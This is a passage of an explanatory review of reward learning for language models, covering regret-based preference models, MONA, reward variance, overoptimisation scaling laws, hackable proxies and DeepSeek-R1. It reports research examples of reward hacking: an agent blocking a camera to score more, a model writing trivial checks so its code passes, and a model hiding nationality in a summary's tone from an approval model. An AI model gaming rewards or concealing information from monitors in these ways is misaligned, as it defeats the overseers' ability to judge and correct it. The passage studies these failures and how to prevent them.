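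An agent that takes the action with the highest score would still walk to the goal, because 1.5 is higher than −0.5. Problems arise when a learning algorithm adds the scores up over time. If any loop has a positive total, the best policy never finishes, and if every loop has a negative total, it always finishes. Either result can be wrong, since some tasks should end and others should continue indefinitely.

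Knox and colleagues checked this explanation in 1,080 runs on 90 very small grid worlds. In 75 runs, using the fitted function as a reward gave a different result from taking the highest-scoring action. The loop totals correctly predicted which method would do better in 73 of those runs, and in the other two both methods were nearly optimal.

Their remedy is to let clips continue after the task has ended, with extra steps in which nothing happens and the reward is fixed at 0. A clip that reaches the goal early then contains fewer real steps than one that does not, so adding a constant to the reward for every real step changes the comparison between them. In tests on 30 grid worlds, this greatly improved the policies that learned from the scores. It also moved the highest score in each state closer to 0, particularly with more data, but did not remove the error completely.

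Subtracting each state's highest score from all the scores in that state would remove it. The researchers advise against this because it could change the best policy if people had actually been comparing partial returns.

### Objections to the regret model

Someone who doesn't know the best way to do a task cannot measure how far a clip departs from it. In *SP3O*, Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) raise this objection and propose a model that adds the reward inside the clip to the reward that the person expects the *observed* policy to earn afterwards. The person then has to guess only how this robot will carry on, and the clip gives some evidence of that. Like regret, this model favours a robot moving towards its goal over one moving away, but it does not subtract the value of the starting state, so it gives a clip credit for starting in a good position.

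The delivery experiment partly answers this objection, since regret predicted choices better even though the best route was often hard to find. But the participants had practised the task and knew what everything was worth. People judging an unfamiliar robot or an answer to a medical question may know much less about the best behaviour.

It is also uncertain whether people disregard luck. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on how researchers instruct them and present the clips. The delivery task had no chance events, so it could not test this. In the follow-up, Knox and colleagues suggest looking for ways to lead people to follow a chosen model. The model's accuracy would then depend partly on training and interface design.

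A practical drawback of regret is that calculating it exactly would take a lot of computation. Regret depends on the best policy under a reward that is still being learned, so the task would have to be solved again after every adjustment to that reward. Knox and colleagues avoided this in the delivery task by estimating values from a fixed collection of policies, but doing the same for a language model remains a research problem.

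Some researchers have changed their experiments instead. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) avoids labelling short clips by their summed reward because these labels do not match human judgments. It compares whole attempts, although this makes it harder to learn which steps deserve credit.

### Forecasts inside the reward

Paul Christiano reached a similar idea by asking how to reward an action whose effects appear decades later. A person who cares about human happiness may want an AI system to help with basic science that will one day improve cancer treatment. The system could in principle learn to do this from a reward for happiness, but in practice no learner can try something, wait 40 years for the result and then try again.

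Christiano thinks the only real solution is to make the reward reflect what the overseer expects to happen. The overseer may first watch the action's short-term effects, but must then predict the rest and judge how good it would be. This removes the long wait, but a system rewarded for what a person expects to work will reason about distant consequences no better than that person does. Christiano hopes to treat good reasoning as a short task that people can supervise, and then run that reasoning for longer.

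### Approval in place of outcomes

Christiano presents the limit as a cost. Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried to use it as a safeguard. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, start from the danger that an agent will discover a plan that earns a high reward in a way its overseers neither want nor notice. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains each action on its immediate reward plus an approval score:

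$$r_{\text{MONA}}=r^I+r^A$$

The approval $r^A$ is the overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later. Ordinary reinforcement learning also credits an action with the rewards that actually follow it, but MONA does not. An agent can still learn a long plan, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer.

One of their tests uses a 4 by 4 grid with two boxes, a hole in the corner and a camera pointed at the hole. The designers want the agent to push one box into the hole, where the camera detects it and ends the episode. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes in and loses 0.01 per step, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. But if the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, the episode continues and it can push both boxes in. Even if this takes all 50 steps, it earns $2-0.5=1.5$, while the intended behaviour always earns less than 1.

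Farquhar and colleagues simulated the overseer by calculating the value of each state under the intended policy. Agents trained the ordinary way learned to block the camera, while agents trained with MONA learned to push in a single box, even when training started from a policy that always blocked the camera. Potential-based shaping could not have done this, because it would have left blocking the camera as the best policy.

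The researchers also added random errors to the approval and varied how many steps of future reward the agent considered. With less accurate approval, an agent that looked only one step ahead did the task less reliably. Looking further ahead improved its performance but made it more likely to block the camera. Even with large errors, the agent did well without tampering over an intermediate range of steps, but in a real task nobody would know that range in advance.

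The method works only if approval remains a forecast. In another test, a language model summarised loan applications and then decided on them, using data in which the applicant's nationality determined the supposedly correct decision. When the researchers based approval on the decision that a frozen model made from the summary, the trained model learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone.

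The limit that Christiano describes is looser than it may seem, because judging a step is often easier than finding it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval comes from the value function of an expert's policy, a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as the expert from every state, and that it is optimal if the value function is optimal. But MONA would probably not have learned "Move 37", the move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players at first took for a blunder. Because MONA may miss such moves, the researchers did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose reward hacking people could probably still detect and correct.

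In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) asks Lindner, who co-wrote the paper on this method (MONA), about a test in which a language model writes checks for a program and then writes the program. Ordinary training led the model to write the same trivial check ten times, followed by a program that passed the check without solving the problem. Training with MONA avoided this. Filan objects that a trivial check can be correct, so a judge of correctness should score it as highly as a thorough one. Lindner replies that the language model judge probably scored thorough checks slightly higher, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team did not run the experiment with a judge that scored correctness alone. MONA removes the incentive to prepare a later trick, but the judge may still need to score honest work at least slightly higher.

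Filan also discusses the researcher Richard Ngo's objection that the future an overseer imagines can be wrong. Someone who reads a book's first paragraph may picture a bestseller and approve, without realising that the book will turn out to be propaganda. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a MONA agent still has an incentive to make its actions look more promising than they are, but argue that deception within a single step is usually easier to detect than a plan spread over many steps. They advise keeping each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately.

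## Language models trained on learned preference scores

Companies train chatbots with the same basic method that produced the simulated backflip, except that people compare two answers to a prompt instead of two video clips. Developers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The policy starts as a language model that has already learned to imitate good answers.

The language model learns slowly if the reward model gives its responses scores that are too similar. If training goes on too long, the language model learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

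### Accuracy and reward variance

Developers usually judge a reward model by its *accuracy*, the share of answer pairs that it ranks in the same order as people do. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, argue that training also depends on *reward variance*, which measures how widely the scores spread over the answers the language model is likely to write. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two such answers:

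$$\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(y)-r(y'))^2\big]$$

$\pi$ is the current policy, $y$ and $y'$ are two answers it writes independently to the same prompt, and $r$ is the score. Accuracy depends only on which score is higher, while variance depends on how far apart they are.

Suppose a language model writes four answers equally often, and their true order from best to worst is A, B, C, D. One reward model ranks them correctly but gives them nearly equal scores. Another spreads its scores widely but ranks C above B.

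| | Close scores | Spread scores |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.53 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.52 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.50 | −0.6 |
| Pairs in the right order | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Reward variance | 0.000125 | 0.26 |

The simplest policy stores one adjustable number per answer, and the policy gradient changes each number in proportion to the answer's probability times its advantage. A's advantage is 0.015 with the close scores and 0.6 with the spread scores, so the second reward model raises A's number 40 times as fast. The second model also wrongly scores C above B, but if the four answers are evenly spaced in true quality, average quality still initially rises 40 times as fast as with the first model.

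### A limit on the speed of learning

Razin and colleagues prove a general limit. Let $t_\gamma$ be the training time needed to raise the average reward on some prompt by $\gamma$. This can be the reward model's own score or the true quality of the answers. Then

$$t_\gamma\ \ge\ C\cdot\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and the average runs over the training prompts $x$. The factor $C$ depends on $\gamma$, the maximum length of an answer, any penalty for moving away from the starting model, and how strongly the network's outputs respond to its parameters. If $C$ stays the same, cutting the variance to a thousandth makes the minimum time ten times as long. In the example the variances differ by a factor of 2,080, so the minimum is about 13 times as long with the close scores.

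The proof builds on an earlier result that low reward variance makes the policy gradient small. The gradient is the average of $(r-\bar r)\,\nabla\log\pi$, where $\bar r$ is the mean score. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality bounds its length by the standard deviation of the scores times a factor that depends only on the policy. A pass-or-fail reward with success probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, so the gradient is also small for a learner that rarely succeeds.

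Razin and colleagues show that the higher-order derivatives of the training objective shrink along with the variance, so a gradient that starts small cannot grow quickly once training begins. Their proof of the limit needs this result because a small initial gradient is not enough by itself. The parameters therefore move slowly, and the average of any reward changes slowly too.

The theorem gives only a minimum time, so high variance does not guarantee fast learning. *MMR1* (2025) proves that, with REINFORCE, the expected improvement is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance. Its training method therefore favours prompts on which the model's attempts vary. The guaranteed improvement is in the training reward, so it helps only if that reward reflects real quality.

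### Accurate scores that train slowly

A perfectly accurate reward model, meaning one that ranks answers in the right order, can still make learning arbitrarily slow if it gives nearly the same score to every answer the policy is likely to write.

Razin and colleagues contrast this with a reward model that places one good answer far above all the others and ranks every other pair wrongly. Its accuracy is at most 2 divided by the number of possible answers, which is practically zero for a language model. But training with it takes time at most proportional to $1/q$, where $q$ is the starting policy's probability of writing the good answer. This reward model is unrealistic, but the contrast shows that accuracy alone does not determine training speed. The full theorem extends this result to almost any pair of accuracy levels.

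The best reward model also depends on the language model being trained. Suppose two emails are equally good, one formal and one friendly, and each of two reward models gives a high score to only one of them. A language model that often writes the formal email and almost never the friendly one will see differences in score that it can learn from under the first reward model, but hardly any under the second. The second reward model works better for a language model that often writes the friendly email and almost never the formal one. A single ranking of reward models therefore can't show which will work best for every language model.

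An accurate reward model is enough for *best-of-n sampling*, which involves no further training of the language model. The language model generates $n$ answers, and the program keeps the one with the highest score. If the reward model is perfectly accurate, that answer is always the best of the $n$, however close the scores are.

### Tests on language models

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. Human ratings are expensive, so they treated the scores of an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They labeled comparisons with ArmoRM and trained five new reward models on the labeled comparisons. The training sets differed in how many comparisons were between Pythia's own answers rather than answers from an existing dataset. They also made a perfectly accurate reward with low variance by squeezing ArmoRM's scores together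 without changing their order. They put all the rewards on the same scale before training Pythia.

| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on dataset answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, all comparisons from Pythia | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned, half from Pythia | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned, none from Pythia | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
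| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's answers. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. These figures come from only a handful of rewards, and including the squeezed one helped make the correlation with accuracy negative, so they do not show that accuracy is harmful.

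In the first couple of passes, training on a learned reward raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did. ArmoRM separated Pythia's answers less clearly than any of the five learned models did. The advantage of a learned reward faded with longer training, as the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall. Reward variance might also help explain why some simulated robots in 2017 did slightly better on a learned reward than on the true one, though Christiano and colleagues did not measure that variance.

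In a second set of experiments, Razin and colleagues used four public reward models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, to train several Pythia and Llama language models. The best reward model differed from one language model to another. One reward model had the highest variance in every case and produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate, so the true reward did not rise correspondingly.

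### What rescaling can fix

Multiplying every score by $c$ multiplies the variance by $c^2$. Such rescaling corrects a difference in units, for example if one reward model scores answers from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 100.

In the example with four answers, dividing each set of scores by its standard deviation, as in GRPO, would remove the whole gap in speed. Average quality would then start to rise about 14% faster with the close scores, because their order is right. But this assumes that the small differences are exactly right and that the gradient is known exactly.

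In real training, small differences between learned scores are partly errors, and rescaling the scores enlarges those errors too. Razin and colleagues add that training estimates the gradient from a limited number of answers, so random noise can dominate the estimate when the rewards have low variance. Multiplying the rewards amplifies this noise. In their preliminary experiments, rescaling did not change the trends. They suggest sampling more answers per prompt, or training reward models to leave a larger margin between good and bad answers.

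*ReDit* (2025) instead adds random noise to rewards that take only a few values, and reports faster convergence. The benefit may come from extra exploration. The variance theorem does not explain it well, because noise that averages to zero leaves the expected update of the basic policy gradient unchanged.

### Errors that speed up learning

Some scoring errors can help training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) examines which answers gain probability during training. The update to an answer is proportional to its probability times its advantage, so a common mediocre answer can gain probability faster than a rare excellent one.

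For example, suppose an excellent answer scores 1 and has a probability of 1%, while a mediocre answer scores 0.8 and has a probability of 20%. The other 79% is spread over many bad answers that score −1. The average score is −0.62, so the excellent answer has an advantage of 1.62 and the mediocre one has an advantage of 1.42. Multiplying each advantage by the answer's probability gives a push of 0.016 for the excellent answer and 0.284 for the mediocre one. Because probabilities must sum to 1, the larger push on the mediocre answer at first makes the excellent answer less likely.

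The policy then settles on the mediocre answer. Nearly all its attempts are now the same, so the reward variance is low and the policy takes a long time to move away from that answer. If the reward model had wrongly given the mediocre answer −1, only the excellent answer would have had a positive advantage, and the policy would have moved straight towards it. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the excellent answer is rare enough. Their proof treats the answers as unrelated. If the two answers share features, learning the mediocre one need not delay learning the excellent one.

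The same problem can arise with partial credit. Shang and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When the model already followed one instruction much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward led it to learn both. When the two instructions were about equally difficult, both rewards usually worked. But for some unequal pairs, partial credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed, so the starting success rates are only a rough guide to whether partial credit will help.

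Some scoring errors do little harm. If a bad answer is scored incorrectly but still below the policy's average, training will generally make it less likely anyway. Shang and colleagues adjusted the usual accuracy measure to ignore such errors, then trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The adjusted measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Developers still have no reliable way to choose a reward model without first using it to train a language model.

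### Summaries that scored too well

Errors in the reward model matter more the longer training continues. OpenAI researchers Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues measured this in an early project on summarising Reddit posts, published as *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They trained a reward model on about 65,000 human comparisons of summaries, then trained language models on its scores.

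People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to those written by the posts' authors 61% of the time. The rate was 43% for a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate human summaries. Part of the improvement came from longer summaries. After the researchers corrected for length, the preference rates of the models trained on feedback fell by about 5 percentage points.

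"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" describes a series of policies trained to pursue an earlier reward model's score with increasing strength. At first people liked the summaries more. With further optimisation they liked them less, although the reward model predicted that they would like them more.

The reward model was quite good by ordinary standards. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger version, with 6.7 billion parameters, scored the original higher 97% of the time. But it was biased towards longer summaries. When a human editor had improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the shorter version higher 63% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time. Training a policy on these scores therefore encourages it to write too much.

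ROUGE, a simpler score that measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary, was even easier to exploit. When the researchers selected summaries by ROUGE score, quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level than with the learned reward.

### The KL penalty

To limit the damage, Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

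If the policy writes an answer ten times as often as the starting model did, the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 2.3. The average of this logarithm over the policy's answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models are identical. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. The penalty discourages the policy from always giving the same answer and keeps its answers similar to those on which the reward model was trained.

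The best policy under this reward has a simple form. For a given prompt, define

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Rearranging the average penalised reward gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so the right-hand side is largest when $\pi=\pi^*$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this solution as tilting the starting model towards high-reward answers. If one answer scores a point higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is multiplied by about 2.7 when $\beta=1$ and by about 22,000 when $\beta=0.1$. Developers have to choose $\beta$ small enough for behaviour to improve but large enough to keep the policy where the scores are reliable.

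### Measuring the rise and fall

Measuring the decline precisely would take a very large number of human comparisons, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, simulated the human judges. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the true scores. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They could then optimise against a proxy and check the gold score at any point.

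They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, and measured the distance from the starting model as $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. For best-of-n, the KL depends only on $n$. It is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 for the best of 1,000 answers. The gold score, counted from zero at the starting model, followed two formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

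Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants that differ between the two methods, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. Near the start, the first term dominates and quality rises. Further out, the second term takes over, and quality falls while the proxy score keeps rising.

For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for $n$ up to 1,000, then checked its predictions for $n$ up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula cannot hold very close to $d=0$, because its slope grows without limit there.

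Larger proxy models slowed the decline. For reinforcement learning, $\beta$ fell steadily as the proxy grew, while $\alpha$ hardly changed. More comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance, whatever their size. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same ones did not help. A larger language model started with better answers and gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL as a smaller model's.

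Random error in the proxy alone cannot explain the fall in quality. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then selects equally for quality and noise, so true quality rises about half as much as the proxy score and never falls.

Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers in that data were always better, the reward model may keep rewarding extra length that is no longer useful. The Atari agents that found loopholes in a frozen reward model were also behaving in ways people had not judged.

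The KL penalty raised the proxy score that the policy could reach at a given distance from the starting model, but not the gold score. Its effect on quality was like that of stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

New comparisons should help more, because they cover the policy's new answers. If training collects new labels and refits the reward model $k$ times, and the policy moves an equal distance each time, the formula predicts an extra gain of $\beta d\log k$. At the distance where the gain from a single round would peak, four rounds would give about 2.4 times that gain. This assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same each time and that the distances add up, but the researchers tested neither assumption.

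The synthetic design also leaves out human mistakes. The gold model was right by definition, but people sometimes approve of answers that only look good. The real decline could therefore begin earlier than the gold score indicates.

Some newer methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly to make preferred answers more likely, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also described the quality of these models, as judged by GPT-4. A simple quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall in quality is better established than the exact formula.

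### How far more comparisons can take a model

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias derive one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026). They treat training as choosing among answers whose true quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $N$ random answers is on average about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ better than a typical one. Picking it takes a KL of about $\log N$, so a KL of $K$ can improve quality by at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

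The comparisons set a separate limit. A set of $M$ comparisons covers at most $2M$ different answers and provides no information about any others. If a share $p$ of all answers is relevant to a new prompt, the gain $\Delta$ satisfies

$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The ceiling rises slowly with data. Going from a thousand relevant comparisons to a million raises it by only 38%. The formula also suggests that ten times as many comparisons justify training until $K$ is about 2.3 higher. Training beyond that risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

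Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score reached for each. With the smallest proxy and error-free labels, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80% for a curve based on $\sqrt M$ and 57% for a straight line in $M$.

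The evidence is strong for slow growth but weaker for the square root. A curve based on $\log M$ explained 99.0% in the same test, and with noisy labels it fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than the square root did. The experiments selected or reweighted answers from the starting model instead of training a new policy, and no people took part.

### Why a good fit is not enough

A reward model can do well on test comparisons and still lead to bad behaviour. Suppose ordinary answers to a prompt all score about the same, but one worthless answer, which the starting model writes once in a million attempts, scores 2 points more. A test set of 100,000 pairs from the starting model would probably not contain that answer, so the scoring error would not affect the measured accuracy.

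Under the KL penalty, the best policy multiplies this worthless answer's relative probability by $e^{2/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.2$, the factor is about 22,000, and the policy produces the answer about 2% of the time. Halving $\beta$ to 0.1 raises the factor to about 485 million, and the policy then produces almost nothing else.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that the reward model must be reliable on the answers that optimisation will lead the policy to produce. Held-out comparisons don't usually test this, because their answers come from an earlier policy. Shang and colleagues prove that errors on very rare answers have a negligible effect on a policy gradient, but only for a limited training time. The longer the training, the rarer the answers must be for their guarantee to hold.

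Aouad and colleagues cite a related 2023 theorem by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao. In a simple setting, the fitted reward approaches the true one as data accumulates, but a policy trained on the fitted reward can still fail. A policy trained on a pessimistic estimate, which lowers the scores of answers with little evidence, succeeds if the comparisons cover enough of the relevant answers. Combining several reward models also reduces overoptimisation. Razin and colleagues suggest that this could speed up learning too, because several models are less likely to all give different answers nearly equal scores.

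### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy reward is completely safe to optimise. They call a proxy *unhackable* if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. A proxy is hackable if it and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and bedroom and none for the kitchen is unhackable if the robot follows a fixed list of rooms, because a list that scores higher under this proxy is never worse for the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

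The safe proxy becomes hackable once the robot can choose its actions at random. Cleaning only the attic, half the time, earns 0.5 on average under both the proxy and the true reward. Always cleaning the kitchen earns 0 under the proxy but 1 under the true reward, so the worse policy scores higher under the proxy.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if all stochastic policies are allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equal. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so each reward has a direction in the space of these frequencies in which its return rises fastest. Unless the two directions coincide, some small change raises one return and lowers the other. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy does not rule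 out hacking, because small changes in every direction are still possible.

If the set of policies is finite, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. But language models sample words from probabilities that training can adjust continuously, so the finite result gives little reason to expect such a proxy for them.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is very strict, because a single pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if training would never find them. They note that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that its proxy gives no credit for doing so. A hackable proxy can therefore still be useful. They recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy itself before releasing it.

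Laidlaw and colleagues use a less strict definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* adopts. They start with a proxy that correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of a reference policy, and they define hacking as the case where the best policy under the proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy. By this standard, a chatbot that ends up worse than its best version but better than its starting model has not hacked its reward. This definition is closer to what a developer needs to know, but a model can lose much of the possible improvement without counting as hacking.

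### Alternatives to staying close

The KL penalty also restricts useful changes. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the penalty slows training and that some developers have dropped it for tasks where fixed rules check the answer. Dropping it increases the risk of reward hacking when the reward comes from a learned reward model or a language model acting as judge.

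They propose penalising the squared length of the policy gradient instead, because exploits are often sharp peaks in the score. For example, a judge may give a wrong answer a high score because of its formatting, when the same answer in a slightly different layout would score low. If true quality changes smoothly, a sudden jump in score between similar answers is probably an error. Penalising large gradients steers training towards broader peaks, where small changes affect the score less.

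In one experiment, a small Qwen model learned grade-school mathematics from the scores of a judge, a larger Qwen model that had access to the correct answers. Without the new penalty, the gradient grew sharply as the policy began to fool the judge and the policy's true accuracy collapsed. With the penalty, the policy did not learn to fool the judge and reached higher accuracy. The method also outperformed the KL penalty in tests with learned reward models.

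A related approach keeps the KL penalty but periodically replaces its starting model with a more recent version of the policy. Ackermann and colleagues found that these resets also led to flatter regions, where the reward model was more accurate.

Low reward variance slows learning by making the gradient small, so a penalty on large gradients has to be weak enough not to slow learning too. Ackermann and colleagues' theory also assumes continuous actions, such as the movements of a robot, and applies only loosely to text. The method also targets only sharp peaks. If a reward model overrates all long answers by a similar amount, the peak is broad, and the policy may still learn to write too much.

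## Mathematics and programming with checked results

A program can check a mathematics answer by comparing it with the known one, and it can check code by running it on test cases. These checks do not reward an answer for sounding good, so they are harder to exploit than a learned preference score. But they return only pass or fail, and a policy that chose words at random would never solve a competition problem. Language models can learn from such a sparse reward because they have already learned to predict large amounts of mathematical text and code, and can solve some problems before reinforcement learning begins.

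In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that had learned to predict text, without first training it to imitate worked solutions. They called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

### Two simple rules

The reward for R1-Zero was the sum of two equally weighted parts. The accuracy reward depended on whether the final answer matched the known one or, for programming problems, whether the code passed its tests. The format reward depended on whether the model put its reasoning between two tags. Neither part depended on the content of the reasoning, because the researchers suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model discovered.

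Training used GRPO, with the model generating 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every step. Over 10,400 steps, its average accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised accuracy to 86.7%. On the hardest problems in the MATH test set, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90% during training.

The model also started to write longer answers, check its work and try other approaches. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. No rule rewarded this behaviour directly, but answers that included it were presumably correct more often, so training made it more likely.

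R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the final model, DeepSeek-R1, the researchers started with several thousand readable examples and added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. This reward slightly lowered performance, but they kept it because people preferred the result.

### Why DeepSeek avoided reward models for mathematics

Guo and colleagues decided against learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had found policies learn to exploit them in large-scale training. Retraining the reward model to keep up would have taken a lot of computation and complicated the process. R1-Zero made more than five million attempts, which would have given it many chances to find a reward model's mistakes. A rule that compares two numbers does not become less reliable as the number of attempts grows.

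No rule exists for checking helpfulness, so the final model also learned from preference scores. The researchers trained one reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers and another on 106,000 answers labelled safe or unsafe. They used preference scores only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because they found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

They also found that a language model could judge short answers reliably if it had the correct answer to compare them with. This worked less well for essays and other long texts, which have no single correct version.

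### Some success to start from

GRPO can learn from a pass-or-fail reward only when a group of attempts contains both outcomes. If a model solved every problem 15.6% of the time, R1-Zero's starting rate on the AIME, about 93% of groups of 16 would contain at least one success. Problems vary in difficulty, so the true share would be lower, but still far above the roughly 1.6% expected from a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts.

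DeepSeek-V3-Base's training text contained a large amount of mathematics and code, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues think this exposure lets the model produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning can pick out the good ones.

In their early experiments, models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters did not improve meaningfully on the AIME and tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Models with 32 billion parameters or more improved substantially. But size was not the only factor. The researchers trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, for about 10,000 steps, and it reached 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the version that its developers had trained to follow instructions.

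Developers can also choose problems that suit the model's ability. In *ACE-SQL*, Chen, Jian and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write database queries. Before reinforcement learning, they had it attempt each of 5,637 hard questions 16 times, and kept the 2,913 that it answered correctly between 2 and 14 times. This removed questions for which every attempt in a group would probably have earned the same reward.

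Rare successes cause some difficulty even in mixed groups. Sana, Piovesan and colleagues (2026) argue in *HPO* that the many failures can dominate the update and discourage reasoning that was partly right. They reduce the weight of failures while successes are rare, and restore it as the model improves. They also drop GRPO's division by the standard deviation and change how it adjusts for answer length.

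They tested this on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters that had to diagnose faults in 5G networks. It reached an average reward of 0.84, compared with 0.73 for GRPO. Ignoring failures completely gave only 0.71, and the answers shrank to an average of 16 tokens. Giving failures full weight but keeping the other changes gave 0.72, so most of the gain came from the reduced weight.

The reason it helped is less clear. GRPO's advantages add up to zero within a group, so in a group with 15 failures and one success, the failures together carry only as much weight as the success.

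### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches models to solve new problems or only makes them solve familiar ones more reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt at a problem has an independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of solving it at least once is $1-(1-p)^k$.

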